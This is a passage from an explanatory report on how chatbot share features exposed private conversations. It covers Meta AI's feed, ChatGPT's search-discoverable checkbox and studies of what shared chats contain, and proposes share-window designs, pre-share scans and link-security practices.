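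- familiar controls, such as the phone's standard share menu
- a notice to people who had already posted, explaining how to delete what they had not meant to share

In another version of the petition, the Mozilla Foundation went further and called on Meta to close the feed until it had real privacy protections. It also asked Meta to disclose how many people had unknowingly shared private information, which would have settled the argument about the button.

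Meta contacted Mozilla and "briefly" added a warning screen that users could not skip, according to Mozilla. TechRadar's *I don't like the idea of my conversations with Meta AI* also describes a new warning, but adds that people could still post by accident. Make Tech Easier's *Master These Tricks to Keep Your Meta AI Chats Private* explains that a blue "Public" tag in the chat history marked posted conversations, and that one setting made all of a user's public prompts private. Users had to suspect a problem before they would use either one, and for some posts it was too late because Google had already indexed conversations from the feed. Meta was still allowing this indexing in August 2025, according to Fortune (2025), citing Business Insider.

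Meta then moved the feed towards video by adding Vibes, a stream of short AI-generated clips. Engadget's *Meta now has a feed for AI slop* introduced Vibes as an addition to the app where people had accidentally published private chats. By June 2026, the old feed of images and conversations had "all disappeared", according to Robert Hart of The Verge.

In the current app, prompts are visible only to the user, while profiles and posted videos are public, according to Meta's *What profile information can be seen by other people*. Users can post only AI-generated videos to the feed, with a button labeled "Post to feed", according to Meta's instructions. This label is much better than "Share" because it names the audience. However, choosing "Delete all chats and media" does not delete videos already posted, which users must remove separately.

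Meta had more problems with sharing after it removed conversations from the feed. In September 2026 it launched a personal assistant called Muse (Hall, *Meta AI launches Muse personal agent*, 2026). A month later it paused sharing in Muse after researchers found more than 6,800 links to shared conversations, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026).

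Venmo and Meta AI need different fixes. Venmo exposed people who had not chosen to share anything, so the remedy is to make new payments private by default and make old ones private too. A clearer share button would not have helped those users. Meta AI already kept stored chats private, but people shared them without understanding what the share button did. The remedy there is to change the button's function and label.

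### When a feed of conversations is justified

A company should run a public feed of conversations only if the people posting to it know that strangers will read their posts, and only if the posts would still be useful with the personal details removed. The first condition protects the people who post, and the second protects the partners, colleagues and relatives they write about. The second also tests whether the feed exists to teach people anything.

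Feeds of pictures and videos meet these conditions more easily. The image generator Midjourney and OpenAI's video generator Sora both had pages where users showed their work, but neither product involved text conversations that turned personal, as The Week (2025) noted, citing the Washington Post. People often make pictures to show to others, but they rarely ask about a health problem such as a rash for that reason.

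A feed of conversations would need at least the following:

1. Conversations start out private, and publishing has its own button, away from the one for sending a chat to a friend. The label says where the post will go.
2. The user selects the exchange to publish. The product does not add the rest of the conversation.
3. The post does not carry the user's real name or a link to their social media account unless they add it.
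4. The company keeps health, legal, financial and relationship problems off the feed, even if the author is willing, unless it has a way to protect the other people involved.
5. Authors get a reminder afterwards that the post is public, with a button that removes it. Deleting the original chat removes the post as well.

Before opening the feed to everyone, the company should also check whether people understand the button. It could let a few thousand users post, keep the posts hidden, and ask each user the next day who they think can read them. If one in fifty gives the wrong answer, a feed of 50,000 posts would expose about 1,000 people. If that is unacceptable, the company can fix the button and repeat the test, or instead publish a gallery of examples written for the purpose.

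For ordinary sharing, the evidence on defaults favours sharing with named people unless the user deliberately chooses an open link. Anthropic has moved Claude to this default. Some users will find it a nuisance, and a product for publishing code or recipes might reasonably start with the link. But in a general-purpose chatbot, a programmer who wants to share a bug more widely loses only a few seconds by selecting the link.

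## Telling users who will see what they share

A product with a cautious default can still expose people if it also offers a wider sharing option and describes it in words they misunderstand. This happened with ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI kept shared links out of search results by default, but a checkbox beside the link let users make them searchable.

### The checkbox in ChatGPT

When a ChatGPT user created a share link, a window titled "Public link created" appeared. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces it in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*. The window had a button for copying the link, icons for posting it to LinkedIn, Reddit or X, and an unticked checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable". Smaller text under the checkbox read "Allows it to be shown in web searches". According to CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Blocks ChatGPT Conversations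 From Indexing by Search Engines*, this grey text was the only apparent warning about search engines.

OpenAI introduced the checkbox without a big announcement. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* compares old copies of OpenAI's help page, which indicate roughly when the option appeared. On 26 April 2025, OpenAI was telling users that search engines did not index shared links. Two days later, it was telling them they could turn indexing on. The option was probably about three months old when journalists noticed it, and anyone who had read the help page before the change had good reason to think that shared chats stayed off Google.

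On 30 July, Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations* reported that a Google search for part of the share link's address turned up thousands of chats. People had written about addiction, physical abuse and mental illness. One user described their sex life, unhappiness in a foreign country and family history in detail. Some users had given enough information to identify themselves. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare* reported that the chats also included evaluations of job applicants, proprietary code and confessions of crimes.

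The next day, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, announced that the company was removing the option. He called it a "short-lived experiment to help people discover useful conversations" and said it had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn’t intend to". OpenAI also began working with search engines to remove the pages they had already indexed.

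Reports of how many chats Google had indexed range from about 4,500 to nearly 100,000, mainly because people counted in different ways. Fast Company got the lower figure by counting the results of one Google search, which does not necessarily return every page Google has indexed from a site. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a larger collection that a researcher gave the publication soon afterwards. The researcher had scraped the chats, using a program to copy them from the web in bulk. OpenAI did not dispute the figure. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) gives a third figure, nearly 50,000, for the chats that OpenAI had removed from Google's index on one day.

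The larger figure is the better estimate of how many chats Google exposed, but it does not show how many users made a mistake. Some presumably ticked the box on purpose, and 404 Media found plenty of harmless material, such as requests for LinkedIn posts. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) used software to examine about 100,000 shared chats from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, and the software flagged 8% as putting someone's privacy at risk. If that proportion held for the ChatGPT collection, about 8,000 of its chats would be risky. ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users at the time, or roughly 7,000 for every indexed chat.

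### The argument that users chose to share

OpenAI at first defended the labelling as "sufficiently clear" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). This was reasonable, because a user had to pick a chat, create a link, and tick a box that mentioned web searches. Anyone who ignored the box got a link that OpenAI kept out of search results. Some online commenters were baffled that anybody could misunderstand this.

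Willison thinks the confusion was justified. To understand the checkbox, a user had to know that a web address can be impossible to guess but still open to anyone who has it. They also had to know that search engines keep an index, that ChatGPT could control whether its pages were included, and that "web searches" meant Google and its rivals rather than the search feature inside ChatGPT. The word "discoverable" is jargon, and the window's title added to the confusion by already calling the link public, so a user could easily think that making it discoverable changed very little.

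Willison also points out that hardly anyone who wants to show a chat to a friend wants it on Google too. A sensible user might therefore assume that the checkbox does something else, since a company would be unlikely to offer such an odd choice in the middle of an ordinary task. Users who misread it weren't necessarily careless. Fast Company suggests that some people pressed "Share" only to save the link for themselves.

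Anthropic made a similar defence when Claude chats appeared in search results in July 2026. A spokesperson told Axios that links were not discoverable "unless people choose to share them themselves". This defence is weaker than OpenAI's because ChatGPT users had at least ticked a box about web searches, whereas Claude users had only chosen to create a link. According to TechSpot, Anthropic told them in the share window that "anyone with the link" could view the chat, but did not clearly warn them about search engines.

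The provider's choices also affected the outcome. A developer who checked the share links of several chatbots in August 2025 found that search engines had never indexed those of some providers, so even careless users of those products did not have their shared chats appear in Google's results (julian-b.xyz, *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to*, 2025).

### How well people judge their audience

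Companies treat a user's choice of setting as evidence of what the user wanted. More than a decade before chatbots had share links, researchers tested this assumption on Facebook by asking people what they wanted and comparing the answers with their settings.

Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin studied 65 Columbia University students in late 2010 for *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network*. Each student said whether they wanted to show or hide 12 kinds of information, such as posts about alcohol or religion, for each of four groups: friends, friends of friends, members of their network and strangers. Software then searched their profiles for posts whose settings seemed to conflict with those wishes, and the students confirmed which conflicts were real. All 65 had at least one confirmed conflict; 94% were showing something they wanted to hide, and 85% were hiding something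 they wanted to show. Yet 95% had said beforehand that their settings reflected their attitude to privacy.

The study probably makes the problem look worse than it was. Each student had to get 48 combinations of topic and audience right, and a single error was enough to count. Many of the errors also didn't matter much to the students, since they planned to do nothing about 76% of those they confirmed. But the 95% figure is a serious problem for anyone who relies on users' confidence, because people who have misjudged their audience usually don't know it.

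Liu and colleagues tested the companies' argument more directly in a survey of 200 Facebook users. Settings matched users' wishes only 37% of the time overall, and the figure was only slightly higher, at 39%, for photos whose owners had changed the default. However, Facebook applied one setting to a whole album, so some owners may have understood the menu but been unable to give each photo its own audience.

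People also underestimate how many readers they have, even when they know what kind of people those readers are. *Quantifying the Invisible Audience in Social Networks* (Bernstein, Bakshy and colleagues, 2013) compared Facebook users' guesses about their audience with the company's logs. The median guess for a post was 20 friends, while the median audience was 78, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users Underestimate Reach by Factor of Four*. Most of a post's readers leave no trace that its author can see. Similarly, people who create a share link know whom they sent it to but usually not who has opened it.

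Facebook's settings were more complicated than ChatGPT's single checkbox, which appeared when users shared a chat. The Facebook studies therefore cannot show what proportion of ChatGPT users misread the checkbox. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how people understand chatbot share links.

The closest recent evidence is about other chatbot controls. Participants in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) misunderstood a "Local-only Processing" setting. Some thought it stopped chats from syncing between devices, others that it made the chatbot faster, and others that it cut the chatbot off from outside information. They understood opting out of model training better, but some feared that if they didn't opt out, what they confided would appear in other people's chats.

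All this supports the critics on the main point. A click is weak evidence that a user understood the result. Companies could still let people publish chats, but a company that wants to rely on its users' choices should first find out whether they understand what they are choosing. That would take far less effort than having millions of users each learn how search engines work.

### What "anyone with the link" leaves out

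The table compares how companies' help pages describe open links. It draws on OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini, Microsoft for Copilot, xAI (2025) for Grok, and DuckDuckGo's *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai* for Duck.ai. The share windows usually contain less text than the help pages, so the table may overstate how much the products tell users when they share.

| Product | Who can open the chat | What users learn about search engines |
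|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Anyone who has the link | OpenAI does not intend them to index the page, but this does not make the link private |
| Claude (public link) | Anyone who has the link | Anthropic asks them not to list the page but cannot guarantee that all will comply |
| Gemini | Anyone with the link, including people the user did not send it to | Nothing |
| Copilot | Anyone with the link | Nothing |
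| Grok | "anyone you choose to share the link with" | They may index a link that the user posts publicly |
| Duck.ai | Anyone with access to the link | Nothing |

"Anyone with the link" accurately describes who can open a shared page, but not how someone might get the link. The phrase would still be accurate if Google listed the page, because anyone who found it there would have the link too. Users therefore can't tell from the phrase whether the company has asked search engines not to list the page.

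Grok's wording is the most misleading because it suggests that the user picks every reader, when a recipient can forward the link to people the user doesn't know. Gemini's wording is better on this point, but Google also suggests pasting the link into a forum thread without mentioning that search engines crawl forums. The campaign group Privacy International does mention this in *Gemini*, its guide to the chatbot's settings.

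Some companies put information about search engines where few users will see it. Anthropic includes it on a page about public links, but not in its main instructions for sharing a chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* doesn't mention search engines, because the company's warning is on a different help page. xAI had published a warning on a help page by May 2025, but that evidently wasn't enough to keep hundreds of thousands of Grok chats from turning up in search results three months later.

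### A better share window

A better window would begin by asking who should be able to read the chat, and offer two answers in ordinary words:

- "People I choose. They will need to sign in."
- "Anyone who gets the link. People you send it to can pass it on, and strangers can open it without signing in. We ask search engines not to list it."

The option to publish a chat should be on a separate screen that users reach only by looking for it. The button could read "Publish on the web", with a line underneath such as "Anyone can find this chat on Google, including your employer." Mentioning an employer is a stronger warning than the word "public" because it makes users think of a particular reader they might not want.

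Google already distinguishes sending from publishing for Gems, which are customised versions of Gemini that users can build. Google's *Share a Gem from Gemini Apps* lists "Anyone with the link" and "Public", which lets people find the Gem by searching on Google, as separate levels of access. This is clearer than ChatGPT's checkbox, but a hurried user could still pick the wrong level because both are in the same set of options. Sending and publishing should be more separate for a private conversation than for a Gem such as a cooking assistant.

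Companies should also use the word "public" consistently. Anthropic and Google both call an open link a public link, which errs on the side of caution. But a product that also lets people publish to search engines needs a different term for one of the two, or it will repeat the mistake in ChatGPT's window.

Before creating the link, the product should show the user the shared page as a stranger would see it. Copilot opens a preview of what it will share, and OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to review the preview. The preview should start at the first message. If a woman described her miscarriage there while asking for help with an email to HR, she would see that description before sending the link to her sister.

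A delay makes sense for publishing a chat, since nobody is waiting for it to appear on Google, but not for sending a link to someone who may be waiting for it. The product could hold the chat for 24 hours before publishing it, tell the user when it will become public, and let them cancel with one click. This would also help people who understood the sharing window but changed their minds overnight.

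Finally, users need reminders about links they have forgotten. Every product except Copilot describes a list where users can find and delete their links, and Duck.ai's list also shows when each link will expire. These lists help users who already suspect a problem. A short message every month or two ("Four of your chats are open to anyone with the link") would reach the others, and it should include a button to turn the links off.

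### Whether prompts work

In the best-known trial of such prompts, *A Field Trial of Privacy Nudges for Facebook* (2014), Yang Wang and colleagues changed the site for 28 users over six weeks. One change showed users the profile pictures of a few people who would be able to see the post they were writing. Another delayed each post by a few seconds so that users could cancel or edit it. The researchers concluded that reminders about the audience could prevent unintended disclosures without much burden. Users were divided on the delay, and some found it annoying. A trial this small can show that the idea is workable, but not how many mistakes it would prevent among millions of users.

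In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students used a chatbot with a privacy panel. The panel encouraged them to think about what they were disclosing and how to protect it, but their reasoning revealed some flawed or outdated ideas. A prompt can make people stop and think, but if they don't know that search engines can list a shared page, it also has to include that fact.

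The usual objection to warnings is that people learn to click through them. Willison writes that "users don’t read". Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) argues that years of compulsory checkboxes have taught people to tick any box that keeps them from what they want. That would help explain why people ticked ChatGPT's box when they could have copied the link without ticking it. The explanation is plausible, but neither author tested it.

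Warnings sometimes work. *Alice in Warningland*, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt's 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings, found that people clicked through about a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections and about 70% of Chrome's. The researchers took this difference as a sign that a warning's design can matter a great deal. But a share window appears every time somebody shares, not just when something may be wrong, as a browser warning does. If the warning in it is usually irrelevant, people will soon start to ignore it.

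Clear wording may not be enough either. In August 2025, Willison found that Meta AI's share menu clearly described "Post to feed", yet people had been posting private chats by accident. Meta may have improved the wording after those accidents, so this evidence is only suggestive. It is safer to assume that many users will read nothing, and to make the quickest way to share reach only a small audience. Warnings can then be reserved for publishing, so that people see them rarely enough to notice them.

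OpenAI removed the option to let search engines list shared chats. This is probably right for most chatbots, since few people want their chats to appear on Google, and those who do can post the text on a blog.

### Testing the window before launch

A company that offers publishing should test whether people understand it. The testers should resemble the product's users, not its staff, who already know what a search index is. Each tester gets a realistic task, such as sending a chat to a relative, and uses the sharing window without help. The researcher then asks who could read the chat tomorrow, and offers answers such as "only my relative", "anyone who gets the link" and "anyone who searches on Google". Asking testers whether they understood the window would be nearly useless, given that 95% of the Columbia students were happy with settings that turned out to be wrong.

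Even if 300 randomly chosen users take the test and none misreads the window, nearly 1% of all users could still misread it. If the true rate were 1%, the chance that all 300 would read it correctly would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The test therefore makes an error rate above 1% unlikely, at the usual 95% level of confidence. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate after n trials without an error is roughly 3 divided by n.

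Across 10 million shares, an error rate of 1% would mean 100,000 unintended publications if each misreading led to one. That is about the number of ChatGPT chats in the scraped collection. The true figure could be far lower, but the test would not show this. If only one user in a thousand misread the window, there would still be 10,000 unintended publications, and a test with 300 people would find no errors about 74% of the time.

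The table applies the rule of three to larger tests.

| Testers, none of whom misreads the window | Upper limit on the error rate | Unintended publications in 10 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Up to 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 1,000 |

These limits assume that the testers are a random sample of users and behave as users do. People who know they are in a test probably read more carefully than people sharing a chat in everyday use, so the real error rate may well be higher.

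Few companies will recruit 30,000 people to test one window, but they can keep measuring after launch. If a company asked one in a thousand sharers "Who can read this chat now?", 10 million shares would produce up to 10,000 answers from people actually sharing chats. The 24-hour delay would let the company ask before a chat became public, so a user who answered wrongly could still cancel.

A small test is still worth running because it can show in an afternoon that a design is bad. If 15 of the 300 testers think that "discoverable" means their friends can find the chat, about one user in 20 is likely to misread it. If none of them misread it, the company has reason to run a larger test, and to keep publishing rare and easy to reverse in the meantime.

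## Limiting and checking what a shared conversation contains

A user can know who will open a link and still forget what is in the conversation. A product can help by letting users share less of it and by checking what they are about to share.

### One answer or the whole conversation

Suppose the woman who asked a chatbot for help with an email to HR now wants a colleague's opinion of the draft. If she shares the whole conversation, the colleague will see the miscarriage, her partner's reaction and her suspicions about her manager before reaching the email. Sharing only the answer that contains the email leaves those details out unless the chatbot repeated them, as chatbots often do with openings such as "Since you're still recovering from the miscarriage".

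The repeated detail may even come from a different conversation, because ChatGPT saves notes about its users and draws on them later. For example, a miscarriage mentioned in March could resurface in June in an answer about holiday plans. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of the notes without being asked to remember anything, and some notes recorded a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis.

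The table compares three services, using the help pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and DuckDuckGo.

| Service | What the user can share | Uploaded files | Later messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | One answer or the conversation | Can appear | Left out unless the user updates the link |
| Claude, public link | The conversation so far | Left out | Left out unless the user updates the snapshot |
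| Duck.ai | One answer or the conversation so far | Left out | Left out |

A shared conversation can reveal what was in an uploaded file even if the file itself is left out. If someone uploads a medical report and asks what it means, the answer will summarize the report. Duck.ai also shows files that the chatbot generated, as Claude does with artifacts. Anthropic warns that if Claude has used someone's linked financial accounts, a public link can show figures from them in replies and charts.

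Sharing a Claude conversation can reveal attached files to people in the same organisation, but not to outsiders. On Claude's work plans, sharing a generated document used to give viewers access to the conversation's attachments too, according to Anthropic's *Publishing, Remixing, and Sharing Artifacts*. A manager who shared a chart of average pay could have exposed the payroll spreadsheet behind it.

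OpenAI warns that workspace links can include later messages, but its *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)* says these messages are not added automatically. It is safer for employees to assume that they might be. Updating a link carries a similar risk, because someone who wants to add one correction also adds every message between the shared version and the correction.

A third option is to share only selected turns. Yorick's *DeepShare*, a browser add-on for the chatbot DeepSeek, lets users tick the turns they want and export them as an image or text. A share window could do the same for links, with only the latest question and answer ticked by default. Someone who needs help with a long debugging session could still tick everything. Leaving out turns can mislead readers, for instance by hiding an instruction that made the chatbot say something outrageous, so the shared page should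 mark each gap.

### What 100,342 shared chats contained

The best evidence on what people share is *Chatbot Confessions*. In August 2025, Mollaeefar and colleagues collected conversations that search engines had indexed or web archives had saved. They analysed only the users' text in 87,035 conversations from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Gemini and 2,571 from Copilot.

The analysis first used software to find text with a fixed form, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and replace it with coded placeholders. A language model then checked the rest for disclosures with no fixed form, such as a health problem or an employer, and for combinations of details that could identify someone.

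The model scored each disclosure from 1 to 4 on three scales:

- **Sensitivity:** how much harm the information could do.
- **Identifiability:** how directly it points to one person.
- **Exposure:** whether the chat contains the information itself or only mentions that kind of information.

A chat's risk was low if its highest score was 2 or less, medium if it was 3, and high if it was 4. The risk was critical if the chat contained an actual health detail, information about a child, or another highly sensitive item such as a password. For example, "My SSN is 123-45-6789" is critical, but a question about the format of Social Security numbers is still high-risk. That rating would be a poor basis for a warning because the user has disclosed nothing.

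The software found 9,623 disclosures in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1% of the total. It rated 76% of the disclosures low-risk, typically an isolated detail. It rated 1,984 high-risk and 247 critical, so at most 2.2% of conversations contained a high-risk or critical disclosure.

Location was the largest category, with 3,485 disclosures. Personal details such as names and jobs came next with 2,217, followed by identity numbers and account names (1,030), contact details (829), financial information (447), health (327), and passwords or access keys (250).

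Three privacy experts checked 200 of the conversations, and the software's judgments matched the majority's 77.5% of the time. It caught 69 of the 100 chats they considered risky and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. It reported location 24 times (the experts averaged about 12) and personal details 40 times (the experts averaged 68), so location may not be the largest category.

The missed chats also make the 8% figure uncertain. Of the 117 conversations the software passed as harmless, the experts considered 31 risky. If that proportion held for every conversation it passed, about 31% of the whole collection would be risky. That estimate is unreliable because the sample deliberately mixed both kinds of chat and may not be typical, but 8% is more likely too low than too high.

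The researchers gave the software no separate categories for religion, race, political opinions or sexual orientation, because people seldom state these directly and they are hard to judge objectively. A chat in which someone plans how to come out to their parents could therefore pass as harmless. They also did not analyse uploaded files or the chatbots' replies, although the manual check found CVs, medical prescriptions and details that a chatbot had retained from earlier conversations.

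The chats also don't represent everything people share. Many presumably reached search engines because somebody posted the link, and people may be more willing to post a harmless chat than a private one. Zaman and Hoque's software found personal health information in 21% of conversations in full ChatGPT histories, far more than in this collection. They used a broader definition that included diet and sleep, but the gap also suggests that people seldom make their health chats public.

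### Why long conversations are riskier

Of the 2,036 longest conversations, 20% contained a disclosure, about 2.5 times the overall rate. Among the very longest, the proportion often approached or exceeded half. The long conversations had more than 15,000 characters of user text, at least 45 times the median of 335, so they would probably contain more disclosures even if people didn't become careless.

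In the long conversations, 60% of disclosures came in the last quarter of the user's messages, compared with 12% to 15% in each of the other quarters. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may lose awareness of privacy as the conversation goes on. They also accept a simpler explanation, that people give general background early and specific details once they need a finished answer.

The method may exaggerate the pattern. It divides a message's position by the number of messages, so in a chat of two very long messages, the second falls in the last quarter and neither falls in the first. The finding also comes from only 407 conversations.

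Even so, most of the risky text in a long chat could be many screens below the first message, where the preview starts. The preview should therefore also let the user jump to each passage that needs attention.

### How a scan before sharing would work

A scan could find those passages when the user presses "Share", before the service creates the link:

1. Software searches for fixed patterns, such as card numbers, email addresses and access keys.
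2. A language model looks for details without a fixed form, such as "my manager Tom in the Leeds office", and for combinations that could identify someone.
3. The scan suggests a replacement for each passage, such as "[name]" or the vaguer "my manager".
4. The user accepts, edits or ignores each suggestion, then sees the result as a stranger would. The changes affect only the shared copy.

The second step is necessary because pattern matching misses so much. Mollaeefar and colleagues cite *Trust No Bot* (2024), which tested a Microsoft detection service on ChatGPT conversations and concluded that traditional detection was not enough.

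The best place to run the scan depends on who already has the text. OpenAI stores its users' chats, so it can scan them on its own servers without giving them to anyone new, as it would if an outside company ran the scan. Because Duck.ai encrypts shared chats so that DuckDuckGo cannot read them, a scan there would have to run on the user's device.

Running the scan on the device gives the best privacy, but the models that fit there may detect less. Mollaeefar and colleagues kept their chats off outside servers by running a model with 20 billion parameters on their own graphics card, which took roughly ten seconds per conversation. Few phones could run a model that large. OpenAI has released a smaller model, Privacy Filter, that can mask personal details on the user's machine. It recognises eight kinds of data and works less well in languages other than English, according to The Decoder's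 *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text*.

A reasonable compromise is to check the chat on the device for patterns and names, and to offer a fuller check on the provider's servers if the provider already holds the chat.

### What people did with such tools

The closest test of scanning a conversation before sharing it comes from research interviews. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people in the United States about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, one group submitted the transcript unchanged, a second could edit it freely, and a third could also accept suggestions from a language model that highlighted personal details.

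The group with suggestions removed 41.2% of the personal details in their transcripts. The group without suggestions ended up with 2.6% more, because some people added to their answers while editing. Yet both groups felt about equally in control of their privacy. The suggestions did not measurably reduce the quality of the answers, and some people improved on the suggested wording. One person replaced "a major city" with "Northern California".

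The experiment suggests that an "edit before sharing" button would do little by itself. Even with suggestions, the quarter of participants with the most personal details removed only 36% of them, compared with 62% for the quarter with the fewest. The answers were also short, typically 14 words, and reviewing months of chatbot conversations would take far more patience.

Other tools flag personal details before a message reaches the chatbot. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, ten computer science students did realistic tasks, such as searching a housing contract, first without a privacy panel and then with one. The panel, which ran in the browser, let them remove a flagged detail, replace it with a fake one or make it more general. Nobody anonymised anything until the panel was added. Three students then anonymised everything it flagged, five anonymised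 some of it, one sent everything unchanged, and one barely used the chatbot.

The panel was designed to skip some sensitive details, such as financial ones, and it included a note that its list might be incomplete. Only one student looked for details it had missed. Four others noticed such details, or suspected they were there, and left them in. Another thought it was enough to leave out the name at the top of a document.

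The study included ten students, all from one field, so it can show how people come to rely on such a tool but not how common this is. It is also unclear how long the benefits last. A companion paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), points out that studies of earlier tools mostly measured short-term awareness.

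Several students kept names in because they thought the chatbot needed them. *Rescriber* (2024), a browser extension, addresses this by hiding details from the chatbot and restoring them in its reply. A scan before sharing avoids the problem because the chatbot has already answered, so the user only has to consider what the reader needs to know.

### The numbers for 100,000 shares

Suppose people share 100,000 chats and 8.1% of them are risky, as in *Chatbot Confessions*. A hypothetical detector that catches 90% of the 8,100 risky chats and wrongly flags 5% of the 91,900 harmless ones would catch about 7,290 risky chats, miss 810 and raise 4,595 false alarms. The 90% is generous, since the software in the study caught 69% in its test.

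The detector wrongly flags only one harmless chat in 20, but nearly two in five of its warnings are false. Someone who shares 20 harmless chats has a 64% chance of seeing at least one false warning. Many correct warnings would also seem pointless to users, because most of the disclosures in the study were low-risk.

The company could warn only about high and critical risks, which would affect about 2.2% of chats. The table shows why this works only if the detector also makes fewer mistakes.

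| What the detector looks for | Harmless chats wrongly flagged | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any risk (8.1% of chats) | 5% | 7,290 | 810 | 4,595 | 61% |
| High or critical risk (2.2%) | 5% | 1,980 | 220 | 4,890 | 29% |
| High or critical risk (2.2%) | 1% | 1,980 | 220 | 978 | 67% |

In the second row, "harmless" includes chats with minor risks. Serious risks are rarer, so most warnings are false at the same error rate, and users would probably start dismissing the true ones too.

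How users respond to warnings may matter more than how many risky chats the detector misses. In Li and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the people offered suggestions never used one. If a third of the people with a correctly flagged chat ignored the warning, about 2,430 risky chats would be shared unchanged, three times as many as the detector missed. Persuading half of those people to act on the warning would protect about 1,215 chats, while raising the detector's catch rate from 90% to 95% would catch only 405 more.

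Some people will ignore a warning because they doubt the tool, and others will find the warning too reassuring. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) asked people to imagine how a character would respond to an AI estimate of how identifiable his post made him. In one participant's story, he left the post unchanged because "only about 20%" of people fitted the description. In another's, he distrusted the tool, gave up on posting and phoned a friend instead.

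The 810 missed chats pose a similar problem, because the people who wrote them might have checked more carefully without a scan. When a scan finds nothing, a product should therefore never say "No personal information found". It could list what it checked for and still show the preview.

### Is the scan itself an intrusion?

Someone who has just told a chatbot about a miscarriage may not want more software scanning the conversation. Although the provider already stores the conversation, a scan adds a new risk by creating a list of its most sensitive passages. That list would be useful to an advertiser or a thief, and a company that built it to protect users might later use it for other purposes.

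The company can avoid most of this by running the scan only when the user presses "Share", discarding the results once the window closes, and using them for nothing else. Users should be able to skip the scan. With those limits, the intrusion is small compared with publishing the conversation unchecked. If a company won't accept these limits, it should offer only the on-device check.

### Stories that friends would recognise

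Redaction works best when the text itself could cause harm, as with a password or card number, because a reader cannot use it once it is removed from the shared copy. Access keys often have a recognisable form, so a product could detect them with little risk of false alarms and refuse to create a link until the user has removed them.

A story can identify someone even without names or dates. If the scan removed every name and date from the woman's conversation, it would still describe someone who had a miscarriage, took sick leave, and thinks her manager is holding it against her. A stranger would struggle to work out who she is, but a colleague who remembers her absence might recognise her by the second message, and her partner's friends might recognise him. Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing personal details does not guarantee anonymity.

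Vaguer wording doesn't help much against people who already know most of the story. Changing "miscarriage" to "health problem" hides the diagnosis from someone who doesn't know it, but her colleague could still identify her and learn what she thinks of the manager. If the scan removed enough to prevent that, it might leave little to share.

For a conversation like this, the scan should recommend a smaller share instead of more redactions: "This chat tells a personal story. Share only the email?" If the email mentions the miscarriage, she can edit that line in the shared copy. If she wants advice on the whole situation, she can send the full chat to one person she trusts through a restricted link.

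## Controlling who can open a shared link

An open link and a restricted link can look identical in an email, but with a restricted link, the service checks which account the visitor is signed in to before it sends the page.

Anyone who has the address of an open link can read the page. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, calls this kind of address a capability URL in its advice to developers, Jeni Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs*. The links in password-reset emails work the same way. Such an address is in effect a password, but people and software rarely treat web addresses as secrets.

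### Why guessing is not the danger

Tennison recommends putting at least 120 random bits in a shared link's address. A version 4 UUID, a standard kind of identifier, has 122, which allows about 5.3 × 10^36 different addresses. If a service had a billion live links and an attacker tried a million random addresses a second, finding one live link would take about 170 trillion years on average.

- The chance that one guess opens a conversation is 10^9 divided by 5.3 × 10^36, or about 1.9 × 10^-28.
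- The attacker therefore needs about 5.3 × 10^27 guesses, on average, for a first hit.
- At a million guesses a second, that takes 5.3 × 10^21 seconds, or about 1.7 × 10^14 years.

This is roughly 12,000 times the age of the universe, and the attacker would get a random stranger's conversation at the end of it.

The calculation holds only if the address stays long and random. If a service numbers its shared chats, anyone can read the next one by adding 1 to the number in the address. A link shortener can also make addresses easier to guess. Six letters and digits allow about 57 billion combinations, so if a million shared chats had short links of that length, about one guess in 57,000 would open a chat. The same attacker would find about 18 chats a second. Tennison warns developers not to pass capability URLs through shorteners whose links are easier to guess than the original address.

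### How open links get out

People often forward a shared link, and the author of the conversation may not find out. Fortune reported that two Grok users learned their conversations were on Google only when Forbes contacted them. Easy forwarding is also a reason to use open links. In Tennison's example, someone arranging a meeting between organisations can send one link to a contact in each, who can then pass it to the right colleagues.

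Software passes addresses on too, without anyone deciding to:

- When someone pastes a link into a messaging app, the app may fetch the page to build a preview, which everyone in the group then sees.
- Browsers keep addresses in their history and may copy the history to a company's servers. Browser add-ons can read addresses as well.
- Several browsers send addresses to a central server to check for phishing. They have no way of knowing that an address is supposed to be secret.
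- If a shared chat contains a link to another website, the browser may tell that site which page the reader came from.
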